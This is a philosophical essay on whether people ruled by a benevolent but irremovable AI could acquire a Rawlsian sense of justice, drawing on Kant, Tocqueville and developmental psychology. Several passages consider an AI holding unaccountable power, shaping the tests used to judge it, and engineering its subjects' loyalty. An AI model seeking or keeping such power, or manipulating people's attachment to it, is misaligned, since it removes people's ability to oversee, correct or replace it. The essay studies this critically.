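# Whether people under benevolent AI rule could develop a sense of justice in Rawls's sense

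## The question, the case and Rawls's terms

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher whose first book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), set out principles for judging a society's main institutions. In Part Three, he explains why people who live under just institutions would want to keep them just. As children, they obey parents who love them. They then become loyal to associates who do their share, and eventually they want justice for its own sake. Rawls thinks this desire is also part of their own good. The people he describes are citizens with a vote. The question is whether people could still develop this desire if an AI system, or somebody ruling through one, governed them well but they could not hold their ruler to account.

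### The city

The case is a city whose ruler, the *provider*, guarantees all its *subjects* an income, health care and physical safety. Subjects may speak, worship, marry and choose their work as they please, and they may complain about the provider in public. The courts settle disputes between subjects fairly. The provider has kept every promise it has made. But nobody can vote it out, fine it or switch it off, and no court hears cases against it. Subjects can't leave either, because the case follows Rawls in treating a society as if it were closed, with people born into it and spending their lives there.

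The city comes in three versions. In the *silent* version, the provider announces its decisions, such as closing a tram line or raising the guaranteed income by four per cent, without giving reasons. In the *consulting* version, it publishes its reasons, invites objections and sometimes changes its plans in response, but it makes the final decision. In the *temporary* version, the provider also explains and consults, but it trains its subjects to run the courts, the clinics and the budget, and it has promised to hand over control on a fixed date, say thirty years after the city's founding. Until then, nobody can force it to do anything, including keep that promise.

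It matters who the provider is. If the AI system itself rules, all the humans in the city are political equals, since none of them has any political power. If a family or a company board rules through the system, some people hold a power over others that the others can never get, and the subjects have other humans to envy or resent. Human rulers also quarrel, sell their shares and die, so whether their promises continue to be kept depends on their successors. But subjects know what kindness in a human ruler is. It is much less clear whether an AI system bears anybody good will or only behaves as if it did, and Rawls's moral psychology depends on good will that people can recognise. In a mixed case, the AI system appears to rule while someone keeps the means to retrain it. That person is then the real provider, and the subjects may not know about them.

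### What the city lacks

A ruler is *accountable* when it must answer for its decisions to people who can judge the answer and can sanction or remove it. The silent provider meets none of these conditions. Its subjects can form an opinion of the clinics by visiting one, but it gives them no reasons to examine. The consulting provider gives answers, and its subjects judge them openly. But it answers by choice and could stop tomorrow, and when its subjects find an answer bad, nothing changes unless the provider agrees. Because its subjects cannot sanction it, its explanations are a courtesy rather than a duty, and it is not even partly accountable. The temporary provider is in the same position until the date arrives.

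On 24 June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that people should therefore leave most high-stakes decisions to them. The handover would wait for strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, for skill in philosophy, for stable preferences that still change in response to good reasons, and for a good record on smaller tasks such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that one should oppose even a benevolent dictator by saying that taking part in democracy may be valuable only for the decisions it yields. The essay points out that people already leave decisions to elected representatives, deny children the vote and hold no ballots on cancer treatments. But voters can dismiss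 a representative, children grow up, and courts can punish a negligent doctor, and the city has no equivalent of these. The essay prefers an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process for taking power back, which would put it outside the case. The elected "President Claude" that Bentham's Bulldog discussed on Forethought's podcast would also fall outside the case, provided that the next election could remove it. One reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter raised the mixed case, objecting that whoever controls the ruling system captures every institution at once. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, examined the AI tools that governments and companies already use on citizens. They compared current practice with the standards of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and found that it falls short of all five, with deficits in accountability, participation,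 fairness, protection of rights and freedom from coercion. Their comparison is conceptual and treats AI as a channel for political power, so it applies more to people ruling through AI than to AI as ruler. A consulting provider could correct much of what Chung and Schiff object to, such as hidden reasoning and the absence of consultation, and still be irremovable.

The developers of today's AI systems are more accountable than the provider, at least in the United States, but unevenly so across the three parts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the design: companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies get the power to check it.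 That covers answers and some judging. Sanctions will come from New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest fine is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. Removal is the weakest part. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts 2026), a law firm's note of 5 November, describes a draft federal bill under which only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model. The department would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. On 1 December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) still listed government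 authority to halt catastrophically risky models among what a business leaders' group was calling for.

### Rawls's terms

Rawls's subject is the *basic structure*, meaning a society's main political, economic and social institutions. He focuses on it because it shapes, from birth, what people can expect from life and what they hope to become. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems now belong to it. Courts use them to assess defendants for bail and parole, welfare offices to decide who is eligible, and banks to decide who gets a loan. On his reading of Rawls, institutions come under principles of justice if they keep individual choices from adding up to unfair inequality over time, or if they profoundly affect people's life chances, and he thinks such AI systems now meet both conditions. The provider in the city clearly belongs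 to the basic structure, since it runs everything. Gabriel concludes that citizens are entitled to know and to be able to accept the grounds on which such institutions operate, so whoever deploys the systems owes them a public rationale, prior testing and explanations in non-technical language. By that standard, the silent provider wrongs its subjects even if all its decisions are correct.

To find principles for the basic structure, Rawls uses a thought experiment called the *original position*. The parties choose principles for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance": they know general facts about human life, but nothing about the class, the talents or the idea of a good life of the people they choose for. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, the parties want as many "primary goods" as they can get, meaning rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth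 and the social bases of self-respect, and none of them can tilt the principles in anyone's favour. The agreement is hypothetical. A defender of the city can therefore say that it hardly matters whether the subjects ever agreed to the provider, so long as they would have done so under fair conditions. Rawls thinks that the parties would choose otherwise. They would settle on two principles:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have too.
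2. Social and economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, within the limits of fair saving for later generations, and must go with offices open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

The first principle takes precedence over the second. Under this *priority of liberty*, a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never for wealth or welfare.

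The city does well on income and on most of the liberties. It fails on political liberty, the right to vote and to hold office, which Rawls counts among the basic liberties. It also fails the second principle, because the highest office is open to nobody. Rawls considers this kind of exchange, in which people give up political rights for large economic gains, and the priority of liberty is meant to forbid it.

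These institutions are unjust by Rawls's own standard, and he holds that a sense of justice grows under just ones, but that does not settle whether their subjects could acquire it. His account of moral growth is a psychological claim that people answer evident good will with good will and become attached to institutions they see working for their benefit. The subjects have plenty of both to respond to, and whether the missing vote blocks the response has to be shown. People in actual societies also learn to care about justice before it is perfect. Rawls grants that existing societies are seldom well-ordered and that their members still have conceptions of justice. The temporary provider, unlike the other two, can also appeal to Rawls's view that liberty may be restricted for the sake of liberty. It can claim that a period without the vote leads to a secure vote, though it would need to show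 that no quicker way was available and that its subjects could accept the delay.

In a *well-ordered society*, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do. Its institutions also satisfy those principles, and everyone knows that they do. This requirement of public knowledge excludes rule by a beneficial falsehood, such as the myth about the origin of the social classes that Plato's *Republic* recommends. It is also very hard to meet in the silent city, because subjects who see good results but no reasons can only guess at the provider's principles, and a shared guess is not public knowledge. A consulting provider could come much closer to meeting it if what it published were true and its subjects could check it.

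The *sense of justice* is a settled and normally effective desire to apply principles of justice and to act on them. "Normally effective" means that a person who has the desire usually acts on it despite temptation. "Apply" means using the principles to judge cases, including cases in which the authorities are at fault. A subject who follows the rules out of gratitude to the provider does not yet have a sense of justice, and neither does one who likes fairness only when it favours him.

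Rawls needs this desire to explain *stability*, an idea he takes from the study of systems. A system is in equilibrium when it stays as it is unless something outside disturbs it, and the equilibrium is stable when forces inside the system restore it after a disturbance. For Rawls, a society's laws and offices may change a great deal over the years, and the society is still stable if forces within it correct its departures from justice or keep them within tolerable bounds. He gives its members' shared sense of justice a fundamental role among those forces. A hundred quiet years would therefore prove little about the city's stability, since there might have been no disturbance to correct.

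A defender can answer that the provider is part of the system too. When the manager of a clinic takes bribes, the provider notices and dismisses him, which restores justice without any help from the subjects' moral feelings. This is a good answer for ordinary wrongdoing, but it fails when the departure from justice begins with the provider itself, through a flaw, a change of owners or a bad round of retraining. Then only the subjects could put things right, and they would need both the desire to do so and some means of doing it. The city gives them no official means, and the dispute is about whether it leaves them the desire.

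### Telling kinds of allegiance apart

On an ordinary day, all contented subjects behave alike, whatever the reason for their contentment. Three changes would make them behave differently depending on that reason. In the first, a drought empties the reservoirs and the provider cuts the guaranteed income by a third. In the second, the provider tells its engineers to divert the river away from a farming town that is too weak to resist. A benevolent provider would not give that order, so the test is what the subjects are disposed to do if the provider gives it. In the third, the provider disappears overnight and leaves the buildings, the records and the money behind.

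| What the allegiance rests on | Benefits fall | An order to wrong outsiders | The provider disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Support falls too | Subjects obey if it pays | Support ends |
| Love and trust towards the provider | Subjects stay loyal | They obey, perhaps unhappily | They look for a new provider or freeze the old one's rules |
| Loyalty to associates | Subjects hold on while their colleagues do | They go along with their colleagues | They keep working with the people they know |
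| Sense of justice | Subjects ask whether the loss is fairly shared | They refuse and object | They keep the institutions going and reform the unjust ones |

The bottom row describes *self-sustaining allegiance*, which is support for institutions that lasts without reward, threat, manipulation or attachment to a ruler, and that helps correct the institutions when they go wrong.

None of the tests isolates a sense of justice. Subjects who love the provider and subjects who care about justice may accept a fair cut equally calmly, and differ only if the cut is unfair, for instance if it spares one favoured district. Rawls worked out his principles for a single society and touches on relations between states only in passing, so in the river test a subject might be scrupulously just towards fellow subjects and still divert the water, while another might refuse out of pity alone. The provider's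 disappearance tests skill as well as motive, since people who badly want fair courts may not know how to run them. A provider that had engineered its subjects' feelings carefully enough could also produce people who pass all three tests, so the origin of their allegiance needs to be examined separately from its strength.

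## The morality of authority, in children and in adults

A subject who has lived well under the provider all his life may come to love or at least revere it, and obey it for that reason. Rawls thinks that moral life begins in much this way, with a stage he calls the *morality of authority*, in which people follow an authority's precepts because they love and trust it. Most of his discussion concerns small children, but one paragraph describes a version that adults can have. The comparison between the city's subjects and children depends on that paragraph.

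### How the child learns it

A three-year-old whose father tells her not to draw on the wall can't judge whether this is a good rule. According to Rawls, she lacks the knowledge to challenge it, and she won't acquire the idea that a rule might need a justification until much later. She therefore has no reasonable ground for doubting her parents' instructions. For simplicity, Rawls assumes a well-ordered society in which most of parents' instructions to their children are justified.

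A child who has been told not to draw on the wall will still want to. Rawls uses the first of his three psychological laws to explain why she would leave it alone when nobody is looking. If family institutions are just, and the parents love the child and show it by caring for her good, she recognises their love and comes to love them in return. He took the idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in *Emile* (1762) that instinctive attachment turns into love when we perceive that somebody means to do us good.

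Wang's *Rousseauian Heritage of Rawls's Moral Psychology* (2019) sets out the steps by which a child comes to love her parents in return. She sees that they intend to care for her, which assures her of her own worth. Their affection doesn't depend on her behaving well, so she comes to trust them and feel safe in her surroundings. She tries things out, gets better at them and gains self-esteem. Because she connects her parents with all this, she grows fond of them. Rawls insists that she isn't striking a bargain. A child who acted lovingly to get more sweets would be serving a desire she already had, whereas the law describes how a new desire arises.

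A child who loves and trusts her parents tends to accept their rules and wants to be like them. When she breaks a rule, for example by drawing on the wall, she takes their view of what she did and wants to own up and make peace. Rawls calls this feeling *authority guilt*. He admits that in a small child it is hard to distinguish from fear of punishment or of losing her parents' love, but he thinks it is a separate feeling, and that its absence would show a lack of love and trust. Wang calls the stage "proto-moral" because the child does not yet explain her feeling using concepts of right and wrong. Wang also reports a 1996 objection by the philosopher John Deigh, who argued that love brings remorse rather than guilt and that Rawls confused the two. If Deigh is right, a subject who loved the provider but disobeyed it might be sorry to have let it down without thinking that he had broken a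 rule he was bound to keep.

Rawls lists the conditions under which children learn the morality of authority. The parents must love the child and deserve her admiration. Their rules must be clear, justifiable and suited to what she can understand, and they should explain the reasons as far as she can follow them. They must also follow the rules that apply to them, and explain the underlying principles as she grows. Learning fails where the rules are harsh and unjustified, especially where parents enforce them by punishment. Research on parenting gives some support to the condition about explaining reasons. *Authority and moral reasons*, a study of parenting styles, notes a consistent link between children's moral reasoning and parents who both enforce moral rules and draw the child into discussion. The link is a correlation, and children who reason well may also invite more discussion.

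The city's children have parents of their own, so the first law can operate at home whatever the provider is like. Rawls's later stages require people whose capacity for fellow feeling has developed in this way, but they don't require those people to love their ruler. A guaranteed income and fair courts probably help parents to be patient and families to be just. Subjects can therefore get through the first stage without the provider acting as their parent, but there is a danger that it will treat them as children once they are adults.

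### The adult form

Adults can understand why a rule exists and still relate to its author much as a child does. In what Rawls calls a developed morality of authority, people love and trust an authoritative person, or at least accept him as worthy of his position. They think it their duty to follow his precepts without question, and they leave the consequences to him. They prize obedience, humility and fidelity, and regard disobedience, self-will and temerity as the leading vices. To them, questioning an instruction shows distrust and a certain arrogance.

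Better explanations won't necessarily move people beyond the morality of authority. Suppose the consulting provider publishes a faultless account of why it is closing a tram line. Subjects who would have accepted the closure with a bad explanation, or none, remain within the morality of authority even if they have read every page. A subject has moved beyond it when he would object to the closure if the reasons were poor.

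Rawls thinks the principles of justice can allow the morality of authority in practices that need a person in command, such as sailing a ship through a storm or performing surgery as a team. But he gives it only a restricted role in a society's main institutions, because of the principle of equal liberty. A city of millions may also need a commander during an emergency such as a flood or an epidemic. It is much harder to show that it needs one to set next year's guaranteed income, which the subjects could debate for months without the delay endangering anyone.

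The city's laws don't require the attitude Rawls describes, since subjects may complain about the provider in public. It would have to develop as a habit, and conditions in the city favour this. After thirty years of decisions that turned out well, people begin to see a neighbour who still questions each new one as unreasonable.

Rawls returns to the subject when he compares his principles with utilitarianism, the view that institutions should maximise total or average welfare. He writes that a morality of authority for the social order as a whole typically demands self-sacrifice for a higher good. It also belittles individuals and smaller associations, and is likely to encourage self-hatred. This description fits a regime that sends people to die for the nation, but it fits the city poorly because the provider asks very little of its subjects and pays them an income. Rawls seems to have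 had only demanding authorities in mind, and nothing he says rules out a morality of authority that requires full deference but hardly any sacrifice. In the drought, however, the provider would be making the demand Rawls describes if it asked its subjects to bear the cut for the city's sake without showing that the burden was fair.

### Whether the subjects are in a child's position

The subjects most closely resemble small children if they cannot check what the provider tells them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that several of these theories' central requirements fail together once a ruler's mind far surpasses everyone else's. Rost's example is an AI system with a limited mandate, which human institutions can override and must periodically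 reauthorise. The provider has none of these restraints, so whatever goes wrong in Rost's case should go wrong in the city too.

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to follow a ruler's reasoning. The reasoning may be *opaque*, like that of COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in American criminal sentencing, whose developer kept its workings a trade secret. Disclosure or better tools could fix that. Or the reasoning may be *incomprehensible*, meaning that people could not follow it even with every step in front of them. Rost expects incomprehensibility from any system whose advantage is that it thinks in ways people can't.

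People might still judge such a ruler by its results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost considers this account the most promising defence. It requires people to assess the authority's record, but not to understand its reasoning. Legislators can do this with a central bank, because they can see whether inflation has met its target. Rost doubts that it would work with a vastly superior ruler. The ruler's actions would change so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone otherwise, and it could foresee and shape the measures people planned to judge it by.

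The argument is conceptual, and Rost concedes that much depends on the reasoning being incomprehensible rather than opaque. If it is only opaque, the failure of public justification becomes a technical problem that engineers might solve. Rost also considers the objection that a ruler of this kind was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory, and replies that the same standards give mixed verdicts on existing institutions. A further difficulty is that people may be able to check an answer they could not have found. A subject who could never have worked out a timetable for two hundred trams can see whether his own tram connects with the ferry, and the case for closing a line may rest on passenger numbers that a bright teenager could follow. The comparison with children therefore holds only for decisions that subjects can neither reach nor check.

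Even for those decisions, adults know what a justification is. A subject who can't follow the provider's plan for the groundwater still knows that there is reasoning behind it. He can ask a neighbour who studied hydrology, notice that the explanation has changed, or count how many earlier plans worked. A patient trusts a surgeon on similar grounds, and her trust isn't childish just because she can't follow the operation. It would become a morality of authority if she kept trusting the surgeon just as much after many of his patients had died.

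The comparison also concerns what the authority wants for those in its care. Rawls makes the child's growing independence part of what parental love is. Loving parents support her sense of competence, encourage her to master the tasks of growing up and are glad when she takes her own place in the world. All three versions of the city can offer this in private life, where a subject may train as a midwife or open a bakery. They differ over public life:

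- The silent provider has no use for its subjects' political judgement and does nothing to develop it.
- The consulting provider explains its decisions, as Rawls wants parents to do, and arguing with it may make its subjects better judges of policy. But they stay for ever at the age at which parents listen and then decide.
- The temporary provider trains its subjects to take over, as parents do, although nobody can hold it to the date.

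A child also wants to be like her parents and will one day be an adult as they are, but a subject can't become an AI system. An AI ruler can't easily set the example that Rawls asks of parents, because most of the rules it lays down, such as those against theft or not paying rent, don't apply to it. Subjects of a human ruling family could never hold its position either, but they could model themselves on its honesty, because the family has temptations and can be seen to resist them.

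### Kant and Tocqueville on paternal rule

In his 1793 essay *Theory and Practice*, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant called a government that is benevolent towards its people, as a father is towards his children, "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects must wait passively for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and they depend on his kindness to want them to be happy at all. Kant objected on the basis of what people are owed, and did not predict how such a government would affect their characters. He thought that people disagree too much about happiness for any law to be based on it, so the law should secure each person's freedom to seek happiness in his own way, as long as everyone else has the same freedom.

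Only part of this description fits the city. The provider lets its subjects choose their own faith, spouse and work, so it doesn't tell them how to be happy. But they do depend on its kindness. Kant reserves "gracious" for a benefactor whom nobody has a right to coerce. By that definition, the guaranteed income is a gracious gift, even though it arrives regularly.

Critics of the city cannot easily rely on Kant, because his own head of state is unaccountable too. That ruler may coerce everyone without being subject to coercion himself, and the people must obey even a law that threatens to make them unhappy. The lack of sanctions against the ruler therefore cannot be what makes paternal government despotic for Kant. He objects to treating adults as unable to tell what is good for them, and he judges a law by whether a whole people could have agreed to it. A provider that consults the people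 might avoid that objection and pass that test.

Benevolent AI rule would still fail another of Kant's requirements, that citizens be co-legislators, since he holds that an individual will cannot make law for a commonwealth. He counted as co-legislators only men who were their own masters and had some property or skill to live by. Servants and shop assistants had to obey the law and were protected by it, but he called them "co-beneficiaries" rather than citizens. Under AI rule, everyone would have the standing that Kant gave to servants.

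The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville was more concerned with what paternal rule does to people. In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, he foresaw a mild and provident power that would look after everyone's security and pleasures, manage their main concerns and spare them the trouble of thinking. He wrote that it would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it would keep them in perpetual childhood instead. Rawls's description of parental love also implies that authority should prepare people for adulthood, and in public life the silent and consulting providers both fail to do so.

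Tocqueville thought that elections would reduce the evil without removing it, since people would shake off their dependence just long enough to choose a master. He still much preferred this to giving the same powers to a ruler who answers to nobody, which he considered the worst form. A citizen who obeys an elected government can at least imagine that he is obeying himself, which the city's subjects can't do.

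Another of Tocqueville's claims supports the provider. He thought that control over small matters does more damage than control over great ones, because people meet it every day and it gradually wears down their will. A provider that set the budget and left daily life alone would avoid the interference that worried him most. He would have feared a city in which the system also plans the subjects' meals, settles their quarrels and picks their courses of study, even if they may always decline its advice. But Tocqueville had no such government to examine, and his account is a forecast. John Stuart Mill later argued against rule by a good despot on the grounds that people lose abilities they have no occasion to use, a claim that also needs to be tested against evidence.

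### Whether an AI system's care can count as love

The first law depends on love that the other person can recognise. For Rawls, to love someone is to be concerned for her wants and needs and to affirm her sense of her own worth. Loving parents intend to care for their child, do care for her, and enjoy her company. A benevolent AI ruler plainly provides care. It is much less clear whether it intends anything in the relevant sense, and even more doubtful that it enjoys its subjects' company.

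Some features of the city do favour affection. An AI system could know each of a million subjects by name and remember what each had asked for, which no king could do. The guaranteed income, like a parent's affection, doesn't depend on good behaviour. Rawls also thinks that institutions, and not only parents, can express an unconditional concern for people's good, and that people become attached to them in return. Subjects might grow fond of the city's clinics and courts without first settling what goes on inside the AI. But Rawls finds this concern above all in the guarantee of equal liberty and in the refusal to override anyone's claims for the sake of a larger total benefit. The subjects have seen only how the provider has treated them so far, and they have no guarantee that it will go on treating them that way.

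The harder problem is whether the AI system means well. Rousseau's remark implies that people respond to the will behind a benefit as well as to the benefit itself. If the system has no good will, its subjects may still respond as though it had, just as a baby might love a nurse who was only pretending to care. The law would then depend on a mistake, whereas Rawls writes of the child *recognising* her parents' love, and she can't recognise something that isn't there. The mistake would also matter politically, because learning the truth could destroy the subjects' attachment if they loved the provider for a tenderness it didn't have.

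A system might reliably pursue its subjects' good because that is its aim, without feeling anything or pretending to. Its subjects could recognise this aim from its conduct and describe it accurately. Such concern without affection would probably produce something closer to trust than to love.

Human rulers have the opposite difficulty, because people know that humans can love but find it hard to believe that a company board loves a million strangers, particularly when it profits if they stay calm.

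The adult form of the morality of authority doesn't require love. Rawls says that its followers love and trust the authoritative person *or at least* accept him as worthy of his position. A record of good decisions might be enough for people to accept an AI system in this way. They could then develop a lifelong habit of obeying it, even if it could never satisfy the first law.

### What small children already judge for themselves

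Calling deferential adults childlike assumes that children defer to authority. Rawls took much of his description of the first stage from *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who reported that young children regard an adult's command as sacred and unalterable. Piaget thought they grow out of this by playing games with other children, which teaches them that a group can make and change rules. By about age 11 or 12, according to the textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*, they no longer accept blind obedience. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg expanded Piaget's idea into six stages, and thought that people separate morality from convention and authority only in the late stages, if they reach them.

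In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel tried to explain this late step, but the research showed that children of four already distinguished moral wrongs from conventional ones (Nucci and Turiel, *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, 2009). Moral wrongs, such as hitting, hurt somebody or treat somebody unfairly. Conventional wrongs, such as calling a teacher by her first name, break a rule that could have been different. Turiel, Judith Smetana, Marta Laupa and others went on to ask children about both kinds, and *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even where parents or teachers allow it, "because it hurts", but that using the teacher's first name is fine if she agrees. *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*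 (Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 87 children and adolescents were asked about breaches an authority had permitted, and at every age they accepted the moral breaches less than the conventional ones.

Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues (2000), in *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, asked 95 American children (30 preschoolers, 32 first graders and 33 third graders) whom a child should listen to when his mother and teacher disagree about hitting. In one story, the mother allows him to hit other children anywhere, while the teacher forbids it everywhere. When the story took place at school, 97 per cent chose the teacher, and even in the child's own home 83 per cent did. When the teacher allowed hitting and the mother forbade it, 98 per cent chose the mother at home and 87 per cent at school.

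This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a child who sided with the teacher was still siding with an adult. The youngest children were also nearly as strict in stories about drinking juice out of a bowl, which hurts nobody. In the home condition, 94 per cent of preschoolers said that a mother may not allow hitting, and 87 per cent said that she may not allow drinking juice that way. By third grade, half the children thought that a mother could permit hitting at home. In their reasons for obeying the teacher who forbade hitting, the two older groups mentioned authority (32 per cent) almost as often as other people's welfare (38 per cent). These percentages are rough because the study split each age group between the home and school conditions, leaving only about 15 children of each age in each condition.

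Other work examines what gives someone authority. Laupa (1995), in *Children's Reasoning About Authority in Home and School Contexts*, presented 70 pupils from the first to the sixth grade with people who gave commands to children, for instance to settle a dispute over turns. More pupils accepted the authority of a younger sibling who had been put in charge than that of a knowledgeable adult who had not. This suggests that children already see that knowing more than others doesn't entitle a person to command them. Philosophers have argued the same against defenders of rule by experts. The provider knows more than anyone, but nobody put it in charge. Children born in the city may not notice this, because the provider will have been in charge for as long as they can remember.

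Nucci and Turiel report in their review that, up to about the age of seven, the moral judgements children make for themselves centre on hurting and helping, in acts whose effects they can see directly. Young children don't yet think of fairness as reciprocity, and they struggle when several people's needs conflict. Later development isn't linear. In one story that Nucci and Turiel told older children, a bus passenger drops a ten-dollar note without noticing, and a child who is short of exactly that sum sees it fall. Eight-year-olds generally said that keeping it would be stealing. More than half of the 14-year-olds thought the child had a right to keep it, and one boy explained that the money was "in nowhere land". By 16 or 17, most again said the child had no such right.

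A subject would therefore need no theory of justice to see that an order to beat his neighbour was wrong, since even three-year-olds can see this. But a provider's wrongs would seldom look like hitting. Diverting a river harms people out of sight, and an unfair cut in income sets the needs of several groups against each other. These are closer to the cases that young children find hard to judge and that adolescents find reasons to excuse. Seeing that an order is wrong doesn't guarantee refusal, either. The children in these studies judged stories and didn't have to defy an adult in the room. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, many adults protested but kept giving a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because the experimenter told them to continue.

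"Childlike" is therefore a misleading word for subjects who always defer to the provider. It fits their dependence on a ruler they can't replace fairly well, but it doesn't fit their uncritical deference, because small children can criticise more than Rawls allowed. His first law still holds, since it explains why children come to love their parents and doesn't require that all children's moral ideas come from their parents. His account of the developed morality of authority also holds, but that morality looks less innocent, because an adult who defers without question is setting aside a capacity for judgement that he has had since he was about three.

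Piaget's and Kohlberg's stages remain in textbooks, but many developmental psychologists no longer accept that children start out by equating what is wrong with what adults forbid. Recent research, such as *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* on how preschoolers judge humans and robots, starts from Turiel's distinction instead. The dispute continues, and Nucci and Turiel, who are parties to it, grant that nobody has yet fully worked out a replacement sequence for moral judgement. Rawls needs the stages less than his borrowings suggest. He derives their order from the growing complexity of what people have to learn, first single precepts, then the duties of a role, then general principles, and he doesn't claim that the stages are innate. He does need attachments to particular people to come before attachment to principles, but asking children whether a teacher may permit hitting doesn't test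 that.

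## The morality of association, and whether ruler and ruled can be associates

Children get beyond single precepts when they begin to fill roles. A girl who joins a football team learns that a goalkeeper has different duties from a striker and that the team needs both. Rawls calls this second stage the *morality of association*. People who reach it live up to the standards of their roles out of friendship and trust towards others who do their part. The city's subjects can befriend and trust their neighbours and colleagues, but it is far from clear that their ruler could be an associate too.

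### How people learn a role

Rawls counts families, schools, neighbourhoods, games, workplaces and even the nation as associations. A newcomer learns what a good pupil or colleague does from the other members' approval and disapproval of her conduct. As she grows up, her roles demand more judgement. A goalkeeper has to realise that her teammates see the game differently, work out from their words and movements what they intend, and adjust her own play. Small children find this difficult, which Rawls thinks is partly why the rules for them mostly concern outward behaviour. He points out that anyone who wants to exploit people needs the same skills, so understanding others is not enough to make a person loyal to them.

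Rawls explains loyalty with his second psychological law. It applies to a person who has already learned to love somebody at home and joins an association whose rules everyone knows to be just. When she sees that the other members do their part and intend to, she comes to like and trust them. Wang divides this into three steps: the person recognises that the others' efforts benefit everyone, takes their willingness as a sign of good will, and does her own share in return. Rawls adds that members join one by one or in small groups, so newcomers always have established members to watch, some of whom they will admire and want to be like.

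If the goalkeeper skips training to go to a party and then lets in five goals, she feels what Rawls calls *association guilt*. She wants to make up for it, admits she was unfair to the others, and accepts that the coach may drop her from the next match. She also finds it harder to be angry when a teammate skips training. Rawls thinks that a person with none of these inclinations only appears to have ties to her associates.

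The most demanding role is that of equal citizen. Rawls expects everyone who holds it, not only officials, to have views about the common good. Citizens regard one another as equals and friends, cooperating in a system that they know benefits them all and that is governed by a conception of justice they share. The city's subjects may have political views, but without political rights they can fill this role only in part.

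### Whether the provider can do its part

Rawls doesn't require associates to have equal power. He treats the family as a small association with a definite hierarchy, so the AI's power alone doesn't disqualify it as an associate.

Enforcement is not part of the second law either. Someone who keeps a promise nobody could enforce shows good will more clearly than someone who fears a fine. A defender of the city can therefore argue that thirty years of kept promises are better evidence of the provider's good will than any that could come from an elected government, which has to think about the next election.

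But the provider also writes the rules. Suppose it has promised that the trams will run until midnight, then decides they should stop at eleven. If it can amend the promise in the morning and keep the amended version that night, its record stays perfect but means very little. The members of a football team can tell who has let them down because no player can change the rules on her own. The silent provider may have rules of this kind, but its subjects don't know them. The consulting provider could publish a charter, promise not to change it without five years' notice, and report its own breaches. Nobody could force it to keep the charter, but its subjects could see whether it did, which would give them a fair test of its intentions.

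Even with a charter, the arrangement would not meet Rawls's standard of justice, so it would not satisfy his stated condition for the second law. But people who work for badly organised companies often grow fond of a decent manager, and people in the city could well show a weaker version of the same tendency.

The subjects also seem to have little to offer the provider in return. A goalkeeper needs strikers, but a sufficiently capable AI system could run the clinics without nurses. Its subjects can thank it, obey it and tell it honestly what they want. The last is probably the most valuable, because a ruler has to know what people want to benefit them. But if one subject stopped answering its questions, the provider could estimate his wishes from those of his neighbours.

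When people can't repay good will, they can still respond to it by showing good will to others. Someone who owes a great deal to a patient teacher who has since died may try to be as patient with her own pupils. Subjects could respond to the provider's kindness in the same way, and most of the city's rules already direct their efforts towards one another. A man who waits his turn at the clinic does nothing for the provider, but he does his part in real cooperation with the other patients, who are also subjects.

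People could more easily be associates of a human provider than of an AI system. A ruling family might want admiration or company, which its subjects could give or withhold. Subjects would also find it easier to take up the family's point of view, because they too know what it is to be tired or tempted. They can reason about an AI system's aims, but they can't easily imagine what they would do in its place. The system might understand each of them better than their friends do, but as Rawls's remark about exploitation implies, this wouldn't prove that it wished them well.

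### A housing cooperative

The subjects' relation to one another is much closer to what Rawls had in mind. Suppose sixty households form a housing cooperative. They elect a committee, keep open accounts, take turns clearing the gutters, and give vacant flats to the applicants with the greatest need. A new tenant sees a neighbour on the roof in the rain and takes his turn the next month. When he forgets a turn, he offers to do two to make up for it. The second law can work here just as Rawls describes, whatever the tenants think of the provider.

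A ground-floor flat falls vacant. After two meetings, the members vote to give it to a man who uses a wheelchair, ahead of a family that has waited longer. The provider overrules them and gives it to a nurse, because the nearby clinic is short of night staff.

A single decision of this kind needn't do much harm. Members of housing cooperatives still trust one another even though the law can override their decisions. A superior authority can even make a cooperative fairer. If the committee had been keeping flats for its friends, the excluded applicants would be glad that somebody could stop it. But members of an ordinary cooperative can take the authority to court or vote for people who will change the law, whereas the subjects can only ask the provider to reconsider.

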